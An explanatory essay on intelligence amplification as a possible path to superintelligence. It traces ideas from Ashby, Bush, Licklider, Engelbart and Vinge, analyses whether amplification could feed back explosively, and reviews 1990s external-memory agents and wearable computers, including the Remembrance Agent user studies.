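# Intelligence amplification as a path to superintelligence: personal AI agents, wearable computers and external memory

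## What is intelligence amplification, and how does it differ from artificial intelligence?

Intelligence amplification means using tools to increase what a person can think through or achieve. The tools range from paper to software that acts on its owner's behalf, and some writers expect them to eventually include brain implants. Artificial intelligence (AI) instead aims to build a machine that does the thinking by itself. Since the 1960s, some computer scientists and futurists have held that amplification, taken far enough, could produce superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human brains, without anyone first building a separate machine mind.

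A scientist planning a ten-year study of why memory fails in old age could work alone, relying on what she remembers of the literature, weighing a few considerations at a time and forgetting some of them by the following week. She could instead work with a notebook, a searchable library, a program that simulates the study under different assumptions, and a personal agent (software that acts for one person, using what it knows about them) that brings up a half-forgotten paper as she writes. Her plan would probably improve, and she would still choose the question and decide which simulation to believe. Or she could type a single request to a machine that searches the literature, weighs the possible designs and returns a finished plan, as it would for anyone else who typed that request.

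A rough way to tell amplification from AI is to ask whether the planning would continue if the scientist went home after the first minute. It would stop if she was working with tools, but continue if she had handed the job to the machine. This test works better for invented cases than for real ones, since she might let her agent draft the whole plan and then approve it without reading it. She would nominally be an amplified scientist, even though the machine was doing the thinking.

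### Ashby's amplifier

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby developed the first detailed theory of intelligence amplification. He worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and worried that society's social and economic problems were too hard for anyone to solve. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) argued that waiting for a genius would not help, because intelligence tests find few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. He compared this problem to that of Roman engineers who needed great physical strength. They might have dreamed of breeding stronger slaves, but the advance came when James Watt harnessed steam. A modern workman can use a thousand horsepower, while his own muscles supply about a tenth of one. Amplifying an average IQ of 100 by the same factor of ten thousand would give an IQ of a million.

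The figure of a million is rhetorical, since IQ ranks people against one another and can't be multiplied the way horsepower can. But Ashby did have an argument for the underlying analogy. He argued that solving a problem, whatever intelligence "really" is, requires appropriate selection, which means picking the right answer out of all the possible ones. A child who names the toy hidden under a cover, for example, has picked one word out of all the words she might have said.

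Producing candidate answers is easy on this view. Ashby took a 13-symbol trigonometric equation and supposed that each place could hold any of 50 signs. That gives about 2⁷³ possible strings, so 73 binary digits are enough to encode the right one. If the left and right turns of colliding air molecules count as binary digits, a cubic centimetre of air produces the correct equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. This doesn't show mathematical ability, because the air produces all the wrong equations too. Ashby wrote that a child who learns mathematics becomes "not more but less productive: he becomes selective."

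Ashby argued that a machine can outdo its designer, against the objection that it can select only what the designer built it to select. He replied that medieval engineers could have raised the same objection about power, since no lever gives out more work than a man puts in. A stoker can still keep a whole factory running by shoveling coal, because the process has two stages. He spends a little energy moving the coal, and the coal then releases much more.

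Selection can be amplified in the same way, and it is measured in bits. Picking one of N equally available items is a selection of log₂ N bits. Suppose a man needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a selection of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the telephone directory, which is a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. His one-bit choice has led to a much larger selection, and the extra comes from the directory and the secretary's labour, much as the factory's extra energy comes from the coal.

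For a social problem, Ashby proposed that people state the conditions they want, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. The machine would then try random arrangements until all the conditions held. He had built a small device on this principle, the Homeostat, which had four needles and about 300,000 random settings. Whenever the needles left their central positions, it changed settings until they returned, and Ashby had not foreseen which settings would succeed. Krippendorff's dictionary entry *Intelligence Amplification* reduces the design to two linked systems, one that generates options and another that tests them against an outside criterion until one passes.

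The method's weakness is the time it can take. With a thousand components and a hundred possible values for each, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, too many to test at any conceivable speed. If the machine can settle the components one at a time, it needs only 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one trial a second. So the method works only if a problem can be divided into parts that can be solved separately. Ashby thought that social and economic problems often could be, but he admitted that nobody had explored the question properly.

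Ashby's designer states a criterion and builds the machine, and is then no longer needed. That looks much more like AI than like a scientist being amplified by her tools. Bostrom (2006), in *Converging Cognitive Enhancements*, nevertheless puts Ashby at the head of a tradition that sought to amplify people rather than create artificial minds, and that later included the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Either reading can be defended, depending on whether one looks at who benefits from the selection or at who does it. In this argument, Ashby establishes that a person can set off far more selection than he performs, but gives no reason why the person should stay involved after that.

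### The memex and man-computer symbiosis

Two other early proposals kept a person central to the work. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had coordinated some six thousand American scientists during the Second World War, thought that research was piling up faster than anyone could consult it. Mendel's laws of genetics had gone unnoticed for a generation because his paper did not reach the few readers who could have used it. In *As We May Think*, Bush (1945) blamed indexing, because a library files an item in one place, under one heading, whereas a mind moves from one item to another by association.

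Bush's remedy was an imaginary desk that he called the memex, an "enlarged intimate supplement to his memory". Its owner would keep all his books, letters and notes in it on microfilm and read them on screens set into the top. If he added 5,000 pages a day, he would still need hundreds of years to fill it. Unlike a filing cabinet, the memex would let him link items into trails. He would bring up two items side by side and tap a key, and from then on either one would lead to the other. In Bush's example, a man wonders why the short Turkish bow apparently beat the English longbow in the skirmishes of the Crusades. He links an encyclopedia article to a passage in a history, branches off into textbooks on elasticity and inserts a page of his own analysis. Years later, when a conversation turns to the way peoples resist innovations, he calls up the trail and gives a copy to his friend, who adds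 it to his own memex.

The memex is the model for what later writers call external memory, meaning records outside the brain that a person relies on instead of remembering. Its owner makes all the judgements, such as which records belong together, and Bush held that "for mature thought there is no mechanical substitute." He also imagined a scientist with a walnut-sized camera on his forehead, and wondered whether information might some day pass to and from the nerves without going through eyes and fingers.

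In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider logged his own working hours and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. For example, when he compared six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he needed several hours to make the figures comparable but only a few seconds to see the answer. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, admitted that one man observing himself was a poor sample. The figure is still useful because it implies both a gain from machine help and a limit to that gain. If a machine did all the preparation instantly, the other 15 per cent would still take as long as before, so the work would go at most six or seven times faster unless the thinking itself changed.

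Licklider wanted computers to help people while they were still working out what the problem was, and to answer quickly enough to be part of a train of thought. He called this partnership symbiosis, a term from biology. His example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce, and the insect needs the tree for food. In Licklider's partnership, people would set the goals and criteria, supply the motivation, ask the questions and form the hypotheses. They would also judge what the computer produced and deal with rare situations for which it had no routine. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the clerical work between decisions. They might also offer simple evaluations of a course of action where there was a statistical basis for one. They would play a clearly secondary role in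 recognising patterns and relevance.

Licklider distinguished this partnership from two others. In "mechanically extended man", a phrase he took from an earlier writer, the machine extends a person's arm or eye but contributes nothing of its own. He suggested the name "humanly extended machines" for systems that engineers meant to automate completely but could not, so people do the remaining work. The scientist who approves her agent's plan without reading it is close to becoming part of such a system.

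Licklider did not expect human-computer symbiosis to last. He thought people would set the goals "at least in the early years", but he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. Licklider took this to leave about five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

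### Inside or outside the head, hardware or software

By the 1990s there were many more candidate tools. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist and transhumanist (someone who wants to use technology to take people beyond their present biological limits), sorted them for fellow enthusiasts in *Amplifying Cognition* (1997). He grouped them by whether they work inside or outside the person, and whether they are hardware or software.

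| | Software | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal** | mnemonics, study techniques | drugs, brain implants |
| **External** | personal agents, databases | notebooks, wearable computers |

Mnemonics count as internal software because they are procedures that a brain runs. Medieval students, for instance, memorised a book by imagining its parts in the rooms of a building they knew well and then picturing themselves walking through it. A wearable computer stays on the body, is always on and can sense the wearer's surroundings. A paper notebook belongs to the same category as the wearable computer, and Sandberg considered paper the most powerful cognition amplifier yet known.

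He did not treat the borders between cells as strict. Hardware and software are hard to tell apart inside a brain, and a wearable that runs an agent belongs in two cells. His one generalisation was that better hardware seems to increase quantity, while better software seems to improve quality.

Drugs and genetic methods act only on the brain and don't connect it to anything else. Their measured effects were small when Bostrom reviewed them in 2006. Drugs typically raised test scores by 10 to 20 per cent, with wide differences between individuals, and the known gene variants each accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in intelligence. They come up again below only where the debate about safety depends on them.

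### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

All of these tools help people, but that is a long way from making them superintelligent. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *FAQ* (1998), written for a transhumanist mailing list, defines a superintelligence as "any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field". He counted wisdom and social skills among the fields, so a program that is unbeatable at chess falls well short. Under his definition, a computer, a network of computers or a human brain with extra circuitry could qualify. He reported that transhumanists hoped to become superintelligent themselves, either by uploading their minds to computers or by gradually augmenting their brains, with wearables and agents among the early steps.

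An intellect could be superior in speed or in kind. A human-like mind running at a thousand times normal speed would get through a year's thinking in under nine hours. A mind that was better in kind could grasp things that no human brain would grasp however long it had. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who brought the term "intelligence amplification" into the debate about superhuman minds, illustrated the difference in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" The answer is presumably no, though he allowed that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind before speeding it up might change that. Bostrom accepted the distinction but doubted that the line was sharp. In a later essay, *Superintelligence* (2009), he suggested that machines' advantages in kind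 were harder to predict than their speed and might matter more.

This distinction matters for amplification. A tool that takes over the preparatory work that filled 85 per cent of Licklider's thinking time makes its user faster. It is much less clear that any external tool can make its user's mind qualitatively better while the brain stays the same. Sandberg's remark about software suggests that one can, but the dog example suggests otherwise.

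The British statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would design better ones again, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Bostrom's 2009 version adds that each round takes less time than the one before, and that the whole process might take weeks or even hours.

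Good's argument about machines applies only partly to people with tools. Supporters of amplification can argue that people with better tools can design better tools. But Good's machines can replace every part that does the thinking, while people who improve only their tools keep the same brains, so the speed of human thought still limits each round of design.

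## How was amplification argued to lead to superintelligence?

Three years before Good described machines that design better machines, the American engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed a similar loop that included people. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) wanted to help diplomats, scientists, lawyers and designers understand complicated situations and solve problems they had been unable to solve before. He did not predict superintelligence, but he doubted that a lack of intelligence held people back. He saw no reason why their effectiveness should not improve as much as personal travel had since horses and sailing boats. A jet airliner of 1962 flew about fifty times as fast as a horse trots.

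### A person and tools as one system

Engelbart began by observing that nobody in a modern society works with the brain alone. Someone of ordinary abilities who had grown up without cars, telephones or libraries could not drive through traffic or request a book. This person lacks what Engelbart called augmentation means, which he sorted into four classes. Artifacts are physical objects, including the ones people use to handle symbols, such as paper and computers. Language is the way a person divides the world into concepts and attaches symbols to them. Methodology covers procedures and strategies. Training brings a person's skill with the other three to the point where they are useful. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole combination, which he abbreviated to H-LAM/T, for "Human using Language, Artifacts, and Methodology, in which he is Trained".

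A small change in one part of how a person works can spread to the rest. Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, gave the example of an imaginary typewriter with a pen-like scanner attached. The writer sweeps the scanner over a line of an old draft, and the machine types the line again. At first this only saves typing. But once rearranging text is easy, she can write down her thoughts in any order and sort them later, which lets her follow more complicated arguments. She can also keep special files to draw on as she writes, and those files make still more elaborate ways of working practical. Engelbart concluded that the time a tool saves on its original task is a poor guide to its value. Word processors now do everything this machine was supposed to do, and they have been very useful, but they have not made their users exceptionally intelligent.

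Engelbart at first rejected Ashby's term "intelligence amplification" because he did not expect to raise anyone's native intelligence. He later accepted the term, but attributed the amplified intelligence to the whole system the person is part of, which shows more of what people call intelligence than the person could show alone.

### Augmenting the toolmakers first

Engelbart recommended that researchers begin by augmenting computer programmers, mostly for practical reasons. Programmers can work alone on realistic problems, their material is unambiguous enough for a computer to handle, and it is easy to check whether a program works. He also pointed out that augmentation research consisted largely of programming, so better tools for programmers would speed up the research itself.

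Engelbart proposed letting a group of four to six people work on improving their own programming. They would build quick, rough improvements first and use them to tackle harder ones. If they had no obvious gains after a year or so, they would bring in more scientific methods. Once they had shown that the idea worked, one team would go on making tools for the researchers, and another would adapt the results for outside users. He thought that the original cycle of improvement "could probably spiral upwards indefinitely".

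He called this feature "regeneration", and complained that people who imagined computers helping the mind usually pictured a single improvement. In his view, better ways of handling symbols would lead to better concepts, which would let people organise more powerful ways of handling symbols. The strategy later became known as bootstrapping. The Doug Engelbart Institute applies it to organisations and wants them to double their "Collective IQ" repeatedly, at an increasing rate.

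Engelbart had no measurements to support any of this. In a long fictional demonstration in his report, a researcher called Joe estimates that three augmented people working together are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without the computers.

### Vinge's easier road

Vinge connected amplification to superhuman intelligence. The sped-up dog comes from an essay about what he called the Singularity, the point at which technology creates minds greater than ours and our old ways of predicting the future stop working. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, listed four ways of getting there:

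- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users.
- Interfaces might become so intimate that their users would count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might improve the human brain.

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and it covers any route to superhuman intelligence, not just amplification.

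He called the routes through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification", and thought they were probably much easier than pure AI. He argued that the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans, so building on ourselves should be easier than first working out what we are and then building machines that are all of that. He also cited two ideas from biology as precedents. The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that partnership between organisms drives much of evolution.

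This was a good argument in 1993, when any adult could hold a conversation and no computer could. But it is about how hard it is to start, and is little evidence of how far amplification can go. Breeding a faster horse is easier than inventing the locomotive, and may even be the better investment for a while. The human head start also shrinks if machines can acquire the same abilities without their builders first discovering how the brain produces them. Today's AI systems learned to use language this way, by training on enormous amounts of human writing.

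Vinge wanted researchers to see that ordinary work on networks and interfaces could be as profound as AI, and he suggested projects that computer science departments of the time could have taken on. He proposed giving people access to computers and networks away from their desks, which he expected businesses to pursue anyway. He also suggested letting human intuition guide hill-climbing programs, which search for a good solution by repeatedly making small improvements to the current one. Finally, he proposed letting human-computer teams into chess tournaments, hoping this would do for amplification what admitting computers had done for AI.

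Vinge thought decision-support software was too much like an oracle, and he wanted users to guide the program as much as it guided them. He suggested that designers of software for teams treat the team as a single "combination organism". Such software might keep the group focused on its task and separate each member's expertise from their ego. The Internet was making the fastest progress of any project on his list, and he thought people vastly underestimated it.

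### Wearables, agents and tools that amplify each other

In his 1998 FAQ, Bostrom listed wearables and agents among the early steps toward superintelligence, but he did not explain how they would make someone superintelligent rather than just better informed. His reasons for expecting superintelligence before 2050 all concerned machines. Processor speeds were doubling about every eighteen months, and he expected neuroscience to reveal learning rules that programmers could copy.

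Sandberg gave part of an explanation in his 1997 talk. He argued that working memory, which holds only about seven items, limits how complex people's thinking can be. Tools that hold some of those items for them should therefore raise intelligence as well as memory. Most programs could not work with one another, but he expected that once developers had integrated them, the tools would "amplify not only the human user but also each other."

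Suppose three tools each improve a person's work by half. If their benefits add, the person becomes 2.5 times as effective. If each tool also improves what the others deliver, the benefits multiply, and the person becomes about 3.4 times as effective (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). With ten such tools, the person becomes 6 times as effective if the benefits add and about 58 times if they multiply. But even the multiplied gain stops growing once all the existing tools work together, so runaway growth would need a steady supply of new ones.

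### Is a closely coupled person already superhuman?

The case for amplification combines two independent claims. The first is that a person coupled closely enough to a computer already counts as a superhuman intelligence. The second is that amplified people build better amplifiers, which raise their abilities further. Engelbart made only the second claim, while Vinge made both.

Vinge supported the threshold claim by arguing that someone with a PhD and a good workstation, even without a network connection, could probably get the maximum score on any written intelligence test. This may well have been true, but it doesn't show that the person would greatly outperform the best human brains in scientific creativity or social skill, as Bostrom's definition requires. A perfect score mostly shows that the test wasn't designed for people with workstations. A vocabulary question, for example, measures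 intelligence only because people who have picked up a lot of words also tend to be good at other kinds of thinking. Someone who looks the word up gets the same mark without providing the same evidence.

The answer also depends on whom we compare the amplified person with. A clerk with pencil and paper is superhuman at long multiplication compared with someone who has no tools. Engelbart remarked that in a very real sense "artificial intelligence" had been developing for centuries. By this standard, the threshold claim is true but not very interesting, because people crossed the threshold when they learned to write. The amplified person is ordinary, however, when compared with other people who have the same tools.

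For the claim to be both true and important, a person working with a machine would have to beat well-equipped experts by a wide margin in practically every field, and the machine would have to do worse without the person. Vinge did not state the second condition, but without it a scientist who approves her agent's plans without reading them would count as superintelligent. Joe's fictional demonstration is close to the borderline. He starts a program that helps him name and define a new concept, and he answers its questions for about a minute. He explains that the computer is now "in the executive seat". The definition is still partly Joe's because it depends on what the concept means to him, but he would have nothing to contribute if the program could predict his answers.

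### Does access to information amount to intelligence?

Vinge wrote that whenever people get better at finding information and passing it on, they have "in some sense" increased their natural intelligence. Ashby's theory gives this some support, because if intelligence is appropriate selection, then anything that helps a person pick the right item out of 50,000 adds to it. Some problems stay unsolved because people lack a single fact, as the neglect of Mendel's paper showed.

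But having information is different from understanding it. Sandberg noted that mnemonics can improve memory for some kinds of data by a factor of ten or a hundred, but don't provide understanding by themselves. A patient with a complete medical library can look up every word in his scan report and still not know which finding should worry him. A radiologist gets far more from the same library because she knows what to look for. So access to information helps people most where they already understand a good deal.

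Engelbart took a similar view. He thought that the decision that finally solves a problem comes from how ideas are organised in a person's head, and that most of the work people do with their tools helps build up that organisation. But he also thought that easy access might change how people think over time. He imagined a pocket device, cheap enough for almost everyone, that could show a dictionary definition in under three seconds, and asked how it would affect people's vocabularies, schools and willingness to explore unfamiliar subjects. He asked this because he hypothesised that how people handle symbols outside their heads affects their language and their capacity for intellectual work. He assumed this for the sake of discussion and did not claim to have proved it.

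If he was right, access to information raises intelligence, but only through years of use. A personal agent could help much faster by picking out the one relevant paper before its owner knows to ask for it. But the agent would be making the selection, so these faster gains would depend less on the owner, who may understand no more than before.

### Do amplified people build ever better amplifiers?

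To test the feedback claim, suppose that intellectual effectiveness could be scored in points, and that a first round of tools adds 20 points to everyone who builds tools. They use their new abilities to build a second round, and so on. If each round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain is 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, which approaches 40. If each adds 1.1 times as much, the total is 20 + 22 + 24.2 + …, which grows without limit. In general, if each gain is r times the last, the total approaches 20 ÷ (1 − r) when r is below 1 and grows without limit when r is 1 or more.

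| Each gain as a multiple of the last (r) | Points after 5 rounds | After 10 | After 20 | After 30 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 82 | 130 | 176 | 192 | 200 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 600 | none |
| 1.1 | 122 | 319 | 1,145 | 3,290 | none |

Amplified people build better amplifiers in every row, so this loop does not guarantee a runaway. It is also hard to predict the outcome from the early rounds. After five rounds the totals for 0.9 and 1.1 are 82 and 122, which rough measurements could easily fail to distinguish. Amplification could still lead to superintelligence even if the gains have a limit. If superintelligence begins 150 points above today's level, people reach it in the fourteenth round at 0.9 but never at 0.5.

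For r to stay at 1.1, each gain has to make people better at building amplifiers, and by enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work, since people usually find the easy improvements first. Engelbart tried to meet the first requirement by starting with programmers, and his laboratory came closest to testing the idea. In 1968 he showed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a working system with a mouse, linked text and video conferencing. The system was years ahead of its time, but the laboratory never built a growing lead over the rest of the field. The mouse made a lot of people somewhat more productive, but it did not make them much better at inventing the next such device.

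One explanation is that no laboratory controls enough of the loop. The economist Robin Hanson made this argument about technology in general in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), where he held that a small group can suddenly outgrow everyone else only if progress in its field depends on nothing outside that field. Engelbart's group needed other people's processors and displays, and customers willing to learn unfamiliar ways of working. Its inventions ended up improving the whole computer industry, which then improved its own tools at an industry-wide pace.

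Rising difficulty could also hold r down. In a talk on how the Singularity might fail to happen, Vinge (2005) suggested a possible barrier: the effectiveness of software may grow only with the logarithm of hardware power. Going from ten computers to a hundred would then bring no more benefit than going from one to ten. Each further gain of that size would again take ten times as much hardware, so toolmakers would have to become vastly more productive just to keep r at 1.

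Chipmaking is a real example of amplified people building amplifiers, because engineers use existing computers to design new processors. The industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip at a regular pace from 1971 to 2014, but by one leading estimate the productivity of its research fell about eighteenfold over that period. Companies made up the difference with more people and more money. Whether r was above 1 depends on what one counts. Each doubling added twice as many transistors as the one before, so by that measure r was 2. If Vinge's logarithm is right, each doubling gave users only the same benefit as the last, and r was 1. Nobody has a scale for intelligence that would settle which measure is right.

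Thorstad (2024) raised similar doubts about machines in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, where he argued that the case for an explosion among self-improving AI systems rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not adequately supported. The case is at least as hard to make for people with tools, because they can improve only some of the parts that do the thinking.

The parts that can't be improved become bottlenecks. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) asked what it would take for a new technology to make the whole economy grow explosively. Computing power had been doubling about every two years, while consumption per person took about 35 years to double. Making one ingredient of production very cheap does not help much if the others stay expensive. He argued that even nearly free electricity would have only a minor effect at first, because consumers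 pay mostly for delivery. Computers had become cheap very quickly, but training people who understood both computers and the work they were used for had not. In Engelbart's terms, the artifacts had advanced much faster than the training.

Hanson concluded that an explosive technology would have to improve almost every kind of resource, enough to raise the return on even the worst investment anyone makes. He thought no technology had done this so far, although the accumulation of all new technologies might do so in about a century and a half. A supporter of amplification could reply that thinking goes into every kind of work, so a general amplifier of thought is the best candidate. That may be right, but training would still limit the pace of progress as long as people had to learn each new tool before using it to build the next.

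Suppose that a round takes twelve months, nine for programming and three for learning the new tools and finding out what is wrong with them. Even perfect programming tools would only cut the round to three months. At four rounds a year and an r of 1.1, the size of each gain would grow by 46 per cent a year and double in less than two years. This is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth, which the Foresight Institute describes as the normal result of positive feedback, in amplified humans as much as in AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of such loops, shows that growth can head towards infinity at a definite date only if the time for each round rapidly approaches zero.

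Three months of human learning per round would rule that out. Better teaching might shorten the three months, and the people in Engelbart's story became useful after fifteen hours of instruction by the computer. But the time can't approach zero while people remain in the loop. Superintelligence does not require infinite growth, so amplification could still reach it. But the human part of the loop makes an explosion that takes weeks or hours, as Bostrom thought possible for machines, implausible.

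### Vinge's restatement in 2010

Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept the window of 2005 to 2030 but divided the routes differently. Amplification now covered only how intimate an interface could become. He listed networks and their human users as a separate route, and "Digital Gaia", a world full of tiny connected sensors and processors, as another. His similar list of five scenarios from 2008, summarised by Gizmodo, had also included biomedical improvement of the brain, and he thought any of the five could happen by 2030.

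He took his picture of the amplified person from the novelist David Brin. The computer would form "a kind of neo-neocortex", an extra layer on top of the brain's own, and its processing power could keep growing. The organic part would supply what humans have always been good at, such as desire and setting goals. Licklider had also left the goals to people, but he expected them to form the hypotheses and judge the results too.

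Vinge wrote that however good networks became, the human side would never amount to more than a few billion people, while the machine side had much more room to grow. Something similar holds for a single amplified person. If brain and computer contribute equally at the start and the computer's contribution doubles every two years, then after twenty years the computer contributes 1,024 times as much as the brain, or 99.9 per cent of the total. Such a system might pass any threshold and keep improving with no apparent limit. But almost all of the growth would be in the machine, so this version of the argument only works if engineers can make machines that think very well.

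Vinge later gave amplification a smaller role. In 2005 he suggested that it might let researchers keep up with events as the runaway approached. In 2010 he wrote that people with early enhancements would be among the first movers, able to keep up with the opening stages and "perhaps even influence them".

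## How does a computer serve as external memory, and what have the devices achieved?

The owner of Bush's memex could call up a trail years after making it, but only if he remembered that it existed. A searchable archive has the same weakness, since people search only when they suspect there is something to find. In the 1990s, Bradley Rhodes and Thad Starner, two graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built a program that searches continuously without being asked. *Remembrance Agent* (Rhodes and Starner, 1996) explains that people can use an ordinary search to find the deadline for a conference paper, but not if they have forgotten that the conference exists.

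### How the Remembrance Agent works

The Remembrance Agent runs inside a text editor. Every few seconds it compares the words near the cursor with the user's old emails and notes, and lists the closest matches at the bottom of the window, one per line. For an email, the line shows the sender, date and subject, and a key combination opens the full text. The user can base one line on the last 500 words and another on the last 10, so the list covers both the general subject and whatever has just come up.

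The program counts the words in this text without understanding it, and gives rare words more weight than common ones. In his doctoral thesis, *Just-In-Time Information Retrieval*, Rhodes (2000) gave one of the formulas used in a later version. If a word appears in n of the user's N documents, its weight is ln((N − n)/n).

Suppose the scientist who is planning a study of memory in old age has 1,000 notes. The word "hippocampus" (a part of the brain that helps form memories) appears in 10 of them, so its weight is ln(990/10) = 4.6. "Memory" appears in 200, so its weight is ln(800/200) = 1.4. A word that appears in 500 has a weight of ln(500/500) = 0 and doesn't affect the ranking.

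The program multiplies this weight by ln(f + 1)/ln(L), where f is the number of times the word appears in the note and L is the number of different words in the note. This factor grows slowly as the word is repeated. In a note with 100 different words, three mentions of "hippocampus" add 0.3 × 4.6, or about 1.4, to the note's score. "Memory" would have to appear 98 times in such a note to add as much. When the scientist types a sentence containing both words, her few notes on the hippocampus go to the top of the list.

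The program compares only words, so it misses a note that makes the same point in different words. It handles words with several meanings better, because it searches only the user's own documents. An AI researcher who types "agents" gets papers on software, while a chemist gets lists of solvents.

Rhodes and Starner kept the program's list permanently on screen, used no colours and changed it only about every ten seconds, so that the user could easily ignore it. A calendar alarm can interrupt people because it is nearly always right about the meeting, but no formula could reliably tell which old email would be useful. If a line had appeared only when the match was strong, each new line would have drawn the user's eye away from the work, usually to something that wasn't useful.

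This division of labour fits Ashby's account of selection. Finding one note among 1,000 is a selection of about 10 bits. If the right note is among the four on the screen, the program has done about 8 bits of the selection and the user does the other 2. The user's share matters because it includes judging whether the note is worth reading.

### Did it help people write or think better?

Rhodes tested the program by giving people from MIT up to 45 minutes to write an article about student housing. All could search 16,240 articles from the student newspaper. Thirteen also had the Remembrance Agent and a related program that put similar suggestions in the margins of web pages. The comparison group had 12 people, after Rhodes excluded two who had read unusually many articles.

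The people with the agents opened 7.3 different articles on average, compared with 2.8 for the others, and 77 per cent of them ranked the Remembrance Agent as the best of their tools. But two graders who did not know which tools each writer had used found no significant difference between the two groups' essays in the number of facts, the number of references to the newspaper or the logical flow. The essays varied so much that a test with 25 people could easily have missed a modest improvement.

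The test also made searching slightly awkward, because people had to press a key to reach the search page on a separate screen. Two participants told Rhodes that even this put them off. Another thought the search engine gave better results than the agent, but said "I would never bother using the search engine." It seems that saving a few seconds can change what people look at. In a later article, Rhodes and his supervisor, Pattie Maes, drew the stronger conclusion that people with such agents "actually retrieve and use more information" than they would with a search engine (Rhodes and Maes, 2000). The essay test is much better evidence that people retrieve more information than that they use more.

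Among the people who had both the agent and a search engine, those who knew little about housing used the search engine far more than those who knew a lot (a correlation of −0.78). Rhodes's explanation is that the agent needs some text to work from, so it can support an argument the writer already has but can't help a writer who hasn't written anything yet. This fits the earlier example of the radiologist, who gets more out of a medical library than her patient does.

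In another test, nine researchers rated 112 suggestions that the sister program had placed beside their own papers. The average score was 3.3 out of 5 for relevance to the paper but only 2.7 for usefulness. Every suggestion rated highly relevant but useless was for a paper the researcher already knew about, and in 68 per cent of these cases the researcher had written it. The program had no record of what its user still remembered, so a better formula for comparing texts would not have fixed this.

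Rhodes also examined the logs of six people who had chosen to use the Remembrance Agent for months. Over 312 days of use, the program showed them 186,480 suggestions and they opened 197, which is roughly one in 950, or about two every three days.

The logs understate the benefit somewhat, since a single line can be enough to remind someone of a name or a date. Occasionally, one suggestion made a big difference. A colleague of Rhodes's was finishing a proposal when the program kept listing an old email that he thought was irrelevant. He eventually opened it and found a similar proposal from elsewhere in his company. Failing to cite it would have made his own "look pretty silly".

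Sandberg, who used the program in 1997, called it a limited cognition amplifier, which seems about right. A helpful reminder every day or two is worth having, especially from a program that takes almost no effort to ignore, but it does not make anyone much better at solving hard problems.

### The wearable computers of the 1990s

An agent in a text editor is no use to someone walking down a corridor or talking to a colleague, and Starner wanted one that was always available. According to MIT Media Lab's *A brief history of wearable computing*, he began wearing a computer constantly in 1993, the same year he wrote the first version of the Remembrance Agent.

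Starner's design, the Lizzy, fitted into a small shoulder bag. A display in front of one eye showed 25 lines of red text that seemed to float in the air. The wearer typed with one hand on a 17-button keyboard, pressing several buttons at once. The average speed was about 35 words a minute, though Starner could reach 60.

Rhodes adapted the Remembrance Agent to this machine to search by place as well as by text. Satellite positioning located the wearer outdoors, and radio beacons did so inside the laboratory. When the wearer entered a new room, the program tripled the weight of location for one minute, which brought up notes taken in that room. It could also detect people wearing electronic badges, but hardly anyone wore them, so Rhodes used this feature only in demonstrations.

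Starner wanted the computer to do much more than give reminders. In *Wearable Computers as Intelligent Agents*, he wrote that it should share its user's daily experience and use that experience to learn how the user reasons. *Augmented Reality Through Wearable Computing*, by Starner, Mann and colleagues, compared the ideal agent to a butler who stands behind his employer's shoulder and knows all his employer's preferences.

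In an earlier manifesto, quoted in Sandberg's *Post-Human Design* (2021), Starner called for "a life-long relationship between a user and a particular machine interface". He thought that as the two adapted to each other over the years, "a new, integrated being might emerge". He imagined a policeman who never forgets a face and a history teacher who remembers everything he has ever read. Sandberg uses the term "exoself" for a system linked to a person in this cooperative way, so that it extends the mind and body.

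In practice, the user did nearly all the adapting. The Remembrance Agent became more personal as its owner's archive grew, but it did not learn which suggestions the owner found useful. In 1996, Rhodes and Starner planned to add this kind of learning, and in 2000 Rhodes still listed machine learning as future work.

The face-recognition aid for the policeman existed only as a demonstration. The laboratory's software could compare a face with 8,000 stored ones in about a second on a wearable-class processor. But aligning the image first could take around a minute, even on a more powerful machine, so the wearer had to help by centring the other person's head on a mark. Starner and his colleagues showed that the parts could work, but did not test whether wearers recognised more people.

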